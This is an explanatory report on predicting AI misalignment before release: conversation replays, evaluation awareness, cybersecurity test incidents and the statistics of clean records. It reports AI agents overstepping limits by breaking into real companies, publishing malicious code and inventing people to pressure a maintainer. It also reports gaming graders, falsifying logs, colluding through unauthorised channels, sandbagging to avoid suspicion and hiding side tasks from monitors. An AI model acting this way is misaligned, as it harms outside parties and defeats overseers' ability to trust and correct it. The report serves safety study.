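Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the researchers forecast a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

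To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to its own real conversations as well as to GPT-5.2's. When a model replays its own conversations, any difference between its rate in the replay and its rate in real use must come from the simulation, since the conversations are the same kind it handles in real use. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

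### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a chat requires little more than the earlier conversation. Replaying an agent's session is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. Testers could recreate these conditions by giving an unreleased model access to live systems, but the model might then do the damage that the test was supposed to predict.

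OpenAI's solution was to have another model make up the results of the tool calls. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and replayed the last turn of each with GPT-5.5. They gave the model that imitated the tools a good deal of help:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result when GPT-5.5 made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
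- a database of results from tool calls in other sessions
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

To test the simulation's realism, a judge model compared two versions of a session's last turn, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of the extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it. A judge that couldn't tell the versions apart would be wrong 50% of the time. However, the judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have shared some of the imitator's blind spots.

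When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misconduct roughly matched those in real use, which suggests the replays were realistic. With GPT-5.5, the rates were higher in most categories. The paper doesn't compare these forecasts with GPT-5.5's later conduct among employees, so the agent version's predictions haven't yet been tested as the chat version's were.

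The original session is especially helpful for reproducing tool failures, such as a service that stops responding. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misalignment. The record helps less when the new model acts differently from the earlier one. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in July caused problems by continuing where earlier models had stopped. Past that point, the record contains no tool results, so the imitator's output is a guess at what the new model would have found.

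### A version for outsiders

Companies can't share their users' private conversations, so independent evaluators need other conversations to replay. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share them in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the company's private data. For the three models they also forecast from recent private conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. Replaying WildChat also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But WildChat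 correctly predicted which of two models would behave better on a given measure only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The public version was least accurate for behaviours related to agents. For six of these, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An outsider would therefore learn little from the public version about whether an agent reports its work honestly.

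Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the grader could no longer see whether the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. One explanation is that everyday faults are a good predictor of serious ones. Another is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults too, in which case a good score is weaker evidence about serious misconduct than Petri's users might think. Sheahan and Carroll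 don't know which is right. They also admit that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but OpenAI made that one too.

### How often models suspect a test

Replayed conversations contain few of the giveaways found in an ordinary test. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2's finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others are overseeing or grading it. On all three measures, replayed conversations were close to real ones.

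Figures for Anthropic's models come from other methods. The 29% that Verma and Tkeshelashvili quote for Mythos Preview is based on the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter internal measure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The highest figure is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the result.

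| Model and material | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, real conversations | A copy of the model, when asked, called it a test | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2, replayed conversations | The same | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2, standard tests | The same | 98.9–100% |
| GPT-5.2, real conversations | Written reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% |
| GPT-5.2, real conversations | Written statement that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% |
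| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal signs that it was considering whether this was a test | 29% |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a particular choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, one AISI test before release | The model considered whether it was being tested | 96% |

The figures in the last column don't show a trend. For GPT-5.2 in real conversations, the highest figure is about 300 times the lowest, although the model and the kind of material are the same. The 5.4% measures what a model can tell when asked directly, and the question may never have come up during the conversation. Many of the cases behind that figure were false alarms set off by people informally trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. The 96% includes any run in which Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility, even if it then dismissed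 it. It also comes from a different test and method than the 29%, so the two figures don't show that awareness has more than tripled since Mythos Preview.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. A developer that searched only the written output would have thought awareness had fallen, when it had risen.

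None of these figures measures how much better or worse a model behaves because it suspects a test. The 43% comes closest, since it includes only cases where awareness affected a choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

The low rates for replays may also hide higher rates at the moments that matter most. According to a reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention tests during a replay when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last looked at it. This also happens in real use. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found that their agents were most likely to break rules when something blocked their work, so a model may be most suspicious just when researchers want to see its natural behaviour.

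### What a replay can't show

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, the chance that a behaviour never appears in 200,000 replayed messages is

(1 − 1/200,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Even so, a service that answered 100 million messages a day could produce as many as 500 cases a day of a behaviour just below OpenAI's limit. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the skewed sample afterwards. This would help with known dangers, but not with failures that depend on something the old model couldn't do.

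The replay also stops after one reply. If the new model tells someone that a folder is safe to delete, the researchers never see what happens when the person deletes it. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That is plausible for behaviours that a grader can spot in a single reply, but it is weak evidence about harm that builds up over a long collaboration. Each conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies, so the new model is always continuing work that another model began.

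Users change their habits when a model improves, as Anthropic's staff did when they gave Mythos Preview harder tasks and more access. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work as well after a sudden jump in capability. Rates of misconduct often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusted its products during that time. Replaying only the most recent conversations might reduce this problem.

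The main study also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anything done through Codex. Its forecasts therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT use, and an agent could probably do more damage elsewhere.

Finally, the graders look for misalignment partly by reading the model's reasoning, and they will miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A forecast and the later check on it use the same graders, so both could miss the same deception and still agree closely.

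### Learning from users' reactions

A replay leaves out the consequences of a model's responses, which real users' reactions can show. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, to find failures that nobody had thought to track. AI judges first found the conversations, then worked out whether the model had caused the change. Other models grouped the results into common themes.

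In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't specify whether to remove only certain cells or entire rows. The model wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup, and the user lost all their data when they ran it. A grader that saw only the request and the reply might have passed the code, since deleting rows was one reasonable reading of the request. In another case, the model said it would work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited for hours before it said it couldn't do the work.

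Users seem to have missed some of the problems entirely. Someone upset about a personal difficulty may keep asking for advice without realising that the answers are making things worse. The judges could also connect small faults across a conversation. One model ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help, which would have been harmless once, instead of taking the next step.

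The search can also succeed by luck, as in a case Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. A user asked for help rewriting increasingly desperate messages that begged another person for money. The model advised against asking for money but then wrote a polished request for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system picked out the conversation because the messages sounded distressed, though the distress may have been part of the scam.

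Sheahan's team tested whether the judges could find known differences between models without being told what to expect. The judges correctly reported that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer false statements. Newer judge models agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was. OpenAI's o1, then about a year old, wasn't good enough to serve as a judge.

The method depends on users showing that they are unhappy, so it will miss most false reports that they believe, as will the collection of public complaints about agents. A user who discovers the truth a week later will probably complain in a different conversation or not at all.

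## Cybersecurity tests that exposed graver conduct than ordinary use

A search for unhappy users can find only misconduct that a user witnesses. The gravest conduct developers described in 2026 came from agents working without people in cybersecurity tests, and some of those agents attacked real companies. Everyday work inside the developers' own companies produced mostly milder conduct, such as the overeager acts of Mythos Preview. On the face of it, tests run apart from real work exposed worse misalignment than months of shared work did.

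### Four attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't specify which systems they could attack. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

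In each run, a single agent worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and no person sent it a message during the run. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure how well they could hack.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
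| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, then copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that 15 outside machines installed, then entered one firm's database | The session timed out |

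Anthropic believes the 15 machines all belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. Opus 4.7 probably did more damage, since it deleted a user's account and took chat histories. But Anthropic is most worried by Mythos 5 because of how it reasoned.

It identifies biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation, even though it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed, which would not normally be part of a practice exercise. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

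In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic attributed the first three incidents more to operational failure than to misalignment, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted drawing such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed.

The July account also presented the research model's decision to stop as reassuring. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its original good conduct may have been luck.

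Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before. It found no sign that any of the four models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

### Attacks by many agents, and on one maintainer

The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of a hacking test at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored the test. Many of their tasks appeared impossible, and OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898. The company identifies four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. One agent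 hesitated to act against an outside company, then went ahead when another agent gave it permission. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called this severe overreach and dishonesty.

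### How much credit the tests deserve

Tests can combine pressures that seldom occur together in ordinary work. The agents in these exercises had many hours and orders to attack a target, and several had no legitimate way to succeed. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its task to find a solution. AISI notes that this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

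Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude has no instructions to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. If so, someone could work with Mythos 5 for months without learning how serious its misconduct could be.

The same underlying recklessness also appears outside security exercises. Anthropic built simulated software and data tasks that the model couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, and Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. Anthropic also recounts a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. People increasingly give models long tasks without supervision (AISI, 2026), so ordinary work may come to resemble these tests more closely.

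Calling the Claude incidents a success for testing would also be generous. The exercises were designed to measure hacking skill, not to detect misalignment, and they were revealing partly because they weren't properly isolated. In a sealed exercise, Anthropic might have seen only a model that failed to find the hidden information.

The tests meant to detect misalignment gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had never audited a model in a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated, but it has since added such an exercise.

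No one noticed the attacks as they happened, and they were discovered mostly by people going back through the logs. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 old runs and found the first three incidents, the earliest of them from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't detected anything. The search missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January, was found only in August, when staff were gathering material for METR.

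The Hugging Face agents worked on ways to falsify their logs. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successfully falsified record of an action. The falsifications were small and were aimed at the automated scorer, not human investigators, but a later auditor would read the same records.

### What happened when Anthropic recreated the pressure

Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents to learn whether newer models would behave the same way. Each model received a misconfigured exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person, planting harmful code and breaking into an outsider's system. The table also gives results from the sandbox test in ordinary software and data work.

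| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but still took severely harmful actions in almost a third of runs. Their results depended heavily on the scenario. The sandbox test alone would have suggested that Mythos 5.1 had stopped crossing boundaries altogether.

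The percentages are hard to interpret because, in every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation.

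If a model attacks only because it has correctly concluded that its target is not real, the figures overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 gave the same justification while attacking real systems. If the belief is a convenient excuse, a model could also adopt it in real use, so it is not very reassuring that the belief is true in a test.

An experiment on the original Mythos 5 transcript helps to separate these explanations. Anthropic replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to the attack, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. It stopped using that route only when told explicitly that the machine it was connecting to was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a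 simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

This suggests that Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation had little effect on its conduct until the evidence was conclusive. Its 82% therefore can't be dismissed as harmless on the grounds that it recognized the test. The figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are more ambiguous. These two models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severe actions even when they did. But they may have had clues that the environment was simulated, for instance because an AI had written the messages that supposedly came from people.

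Anthropic also had the newer models take over the real transcripts for a single turn, which avoided the need for an invented environment. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours. A single turn also gives very little evidence of how a model would behave over a run of many hours.

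The UK incident offers a rough check on the overall rate of misconduct, because it involved the real internet and nobody was trying to provoke misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. That is far below 82%, although the task was different and the 21% includes less serious actions. Anthropic warns that its replication probably exaggerates the rates, because the model running the scenario tries to elicit bad behaviour.

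Awareness of being tested could also have made the newer models look better behaved than they are. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models after Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the November model is less prone to escape, but this finding also comes from controlled tests, so the same doubt applies.

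Even an accurate replication would supply only part of what a user needs to know. The chance of serious harm in an ordinary session is

P(harm) = P(conditions) × P(harm | conditions)

where the conditions are those that provoke the conduct, such as an impossible task and unclear permission. The replication estimates the second factor, and Anthropic doesn't know the first. Suppose the conditions arise in one session in 100,000. A model that does severe harm in 31% of such sessions would then do so about three times in every million sessions. If they arise in one session in 1,000, the number is about 310. Records of ordinary work are the obvious place to look for the first factor, so the two kinds of evidence are more useful together.

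### Would a human partner have made a difference?

A human partner might have prevented some of these runs from going wrong. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to end it. The command for giving up didn't work, and the model tried it seven more times before the session ended, with nobody there to respond. Someone checking on its progress would probably have called off the exercise.

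When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This required a working way to exit the task but no colleague, so any isolated test could include it.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Some of the apparent safety of ordinary use may therefore come from this set-up rather than from the user.

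Anthropic replayed a run in which Mythos 5 had begun an attack, inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Someone watching the agent would have had much more effect than someone who explained the rules and then left it to work overnight.

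Follow-up questions worked well on Opus 4.7 but poorly on Mythos 5. When asked whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, it admitted every time that it had none. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

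It was also much more candid early on. Around action 70 of nearly 1,900, shortly after choosing its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, it did so in about 15%. If a partner had checked in the next morning, it would have confidently described the work as a simulation. Researchers added all these questions afterwards, and small changes in wording changed the answers, so the percentages are only a guide to how a live conversation would have gone.

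Anthropic ran one of its after-the-event monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real, but about half when that reasoning was hidden. Anthropic's own investigators had also been partly persuaded in July. A human partner might have believed it too, since they would have had the same written reasoning and less time to study it.

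Noticing misconduct isn't enough to prevent harm either. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the significance of what the team had seen, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The company's monitor for reading agents' reasoning wasn't running on the tests. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

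People who work with a model can favour the less aligned version. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on early exercises that rewarded it for accepting legitimate obstacles instead of getting round them. It trained a second version without those exercises and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and alignment tests showed only a slight decline, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

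The person who did most to stop an attack, the maintainer in the UK incident, had no working relationship with Mythos 5 and no deadline that depended on its code. The agent invented supporters to gain trust it hadn't earned. AISI credits human judgement and caution about AI-generated code with preventing the worst outcomes, but says the margin was narrow in several cases.

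## How much a long record without incident proves

Most people who use an agent will never see it attack a stranger's computer. After months of uneventful work, they may conclude that it is safe, and so may a developer with millions of uneventful sessions. We can use statistics to estimate how well such a record supports that conclusion when faults occur at random. The record proves much less if the agent behaves well only because it expects someone to check.

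### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its sessions, and what happens in one session has no effect on the others. The chance of n sessions without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n sessions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on an agent's failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean sessions, for example, a user can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of sessions, because an agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, including zero.

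If an agent has a serious failure once in 10,000 sessions, someone who runs 1,000 sessions a year, or about four each working day, has roughly a 10% chance of seeing it that year (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). About nine in ten such users would finish the year with a clean record even though the agent is faulty. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would take about 30,000 sessions. One person would need 30 years to run that many, but 30 colleagues could do it in a year by pooling their records.

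That assumes people notice every failure. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, they need about 220,000 sessions. More generally, if observers catch a fraction d of failures, the ceiling becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

With d at 13.6%, a user with 1,000 clean sessions can rule out only failure rates above 2.2%, instead of 0.3%.

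Automated monitors can build up far longer records than people can. OpenAI's monitor raised no alert at its highest severity level in tens of millions of internal trajectories. If that means 20 million, and the monitor catches all such conduct, the ceiling on the rate of such conduct is about three cases in 20 million. If the monitor catches only one case in a hundred, the ceiling is about 15 in a million. The record sets no ceiling for misconduct that the monitor never recognises.

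### Similar sessions and changed conditions

The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent, but people tend to work on the same few projects. Suppose a developer's 1,000 sessions cover ten projects, with 100 sessions on each. Survey statisticians deal with such clusters by calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of sessions per project, and ρ measures how much more alike sessions are within a project than across projects, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (interchangeable). If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 sessions provide about as much evidence as 92 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. The formula is only approximate for rare failures, but it shows why a hundred people with ten sessions each can learn more than one person with a thousand.

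A record also doesn't show how an agent behaves in conditions it never faced. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found that their agents broke rules mostly when something blocked their work. A developer whose passwords always work and whose servers never go down could run thousands of sessions without the agent ever being blocked.

The agent changes too. Anthropic released new Mythos models in April, June, September and November 2026. Someone who ran 1,000 sessions a year and switched to each new model would have about 200 sessions with each, enough to put a ceiling of 1.5% on the incident rate. Adding up the sessions from all four would be valid only if the models behaved alike. Users who trust a clean record also tend to give the agent harder jobs and more access, so the record may describe work that the agent no longer does.

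Developers rarely rely on a record of use alone. They also run tests and study the model's internal activity, but these kinds of evidence can share a weakness. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety assessment can be catastrophically wrong even if every piece of evidence is correct, because the uncertainties are correlated. They are mainly concerned with alignment research done by AI agents, which share training data and may share blind spots.

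The same arithmetic applies to records and tests. If three independent checks would each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model's fault is one that none of them can detect, the chance that all three miss it is at least 5%, or 50 times as high.

### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced these problems long before AI agents existed. Aviation authorities want a critical aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can establish such reliability by testing.

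They also rejected a popular shortcut, which is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and assume that the versions fail independently. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving independence would itself take an impractical amount of testing. A developer that uses one language model to monitor another from the same family has a similar problem.

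Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), but approached it as a question of prediction. If someone starts with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate and then sees it work for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will work for a further time t is roughly

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A year without failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of another such year. By the same formula, 1,000 clean sessions give about a 91% chance that the next 100 will be clean. This is useful if a failure would waste an afternoon, but hardly enough if it would destroy a company's records. Anyone who wants more confidence needs other grounds for it, such as knowledge of how the system works.

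The best-known modern version concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety and that developers would need other methods.

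A long record is easier to collect for AI agents than for cars, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and collect millions of sessions within months. But a false report of finished work may go unnoticed indefinitely, whereas someone always notices a fatal crash. The main difficulty with agents is therefore more often a small or unknown chance of detecting a failure (d) than the small number of trials (n) that limits the evidence for cars.

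A worn brake fails whether or not an inspector is in the car. But if an agent behaves differently when someone is watching, a longer record without incident may not help at all in judging whether to trust it.

### An agent that waits

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and it shows why. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a fault, and that the fault, if present, shows itself in 1% of sessions. After n clean sessions, the chance that the agent has the fault is

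P = (0.1 × 0.99ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.9)

The probability that the agent is faulty falls to about 4% after 100 clean sessions and about 0.5% after 300, because a faulty agent would probably have had an incident by then.

A deceptive agent that behaves well whenever someone watches would produce a clean session every time. In that case 0.99 becomes 1, and the probability stays at 10% however many sessions the user adds. The table compares these two cases with an agent that occasionally gives itself away. All three start at 10%.

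| How often the problem shows | After 100 clean sessions | After 10,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 sessions | 3.9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 9.9% | 3.9% | almost 0 |
| Never while someone watches | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 by asking, "if the model were deceptive and misaligned, wouldn't you have observed the same things"? Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was dangerous, but said very little of this doubt came from the evidence in the card. In Bayesian terms, evidence that is equally likely whether or not a model is misaligned should not change anyone's opinion about whether it is.

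A clean record also changes what kind of risk remains. Suppose a developer starts with an 85% chance that its agent is sound, a 10% chance that it has the visible fault and a 5% chance that it is deceptive. After 300 clean sessions, the chance of the visible fault has fallen to about 0.5%, while the chance of deception has risen slightly, to 5.5%. The total risk has fallen from 15% to about 6%, but deception now accounts for about 91% of it, up from a third. Further clean sessions will hardly reduce the chance of deception.

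The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of such an agent in *Superintelligence* (2014), and called its change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". While an AI is weak, cooperating is a good strategy whatever its goals are, because people reward good behaviour with more freedom. If its goals conflict with theirs, it waits to act on them until it is too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom imagines that smarter systems consistently have fewer accidents for a time, so people come to see intelligence as a sign of safety. They would then place the most trust in the smartest system, which would also be the best able to wait until nobody could stop it.

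### How hard it is never to slip

The usual reply is that no real agent could be so perfectly disciplined. It would have to recognise every occasion on which someone might be watching, across millions of sessions with different users and tasks, and its copies would have to reach the same decisions without consulting one another. If an agent handles ten million sessions and has a 7 in 100 million chance of giving itself away in each, it has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once. It would also have to hide its plan to deceive from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

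This was a strong reply for the models of 2025. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that took more than tens of minutes and would have failed at complex sabotage often enough for someone to notice the tendency. In one test, the model had to sabotage its work rarely enough to avoid being caught by occasional spot-checks. It performed extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use. It was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored work were obviously different, which is the easiest case for an agent waiting for a chance. Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of its assessments.

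By April 2026, Mythos Preview could work for hours without help, so its general unreliability was less reassuring. Anthropic instead tested whether it could keep secrets. In one test, researchers gave the model a password it was told never to reveal, and an investigator model tried to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent Claude models reliably kept the password secret, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

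In another test, the model had to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. When told to attempt only tasks it was confident it could hide, it tried just one and escaped detection in about 35% of attempts. A model that misbehaves very rarely could easily pass an audit, so Anthropic also asked models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. In realistic conditions, with no obvious source of randomness, the models almost stopped performing the action.

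These results suggest that Mythos Preview would have had trouble hiding complex plans. But the tests put the secret in the prompt, and a goal that a model acquired in training might be easier to hide. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. In a separate test of research ability, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good results to choose from and submitted a worse one to attract less suspicion.

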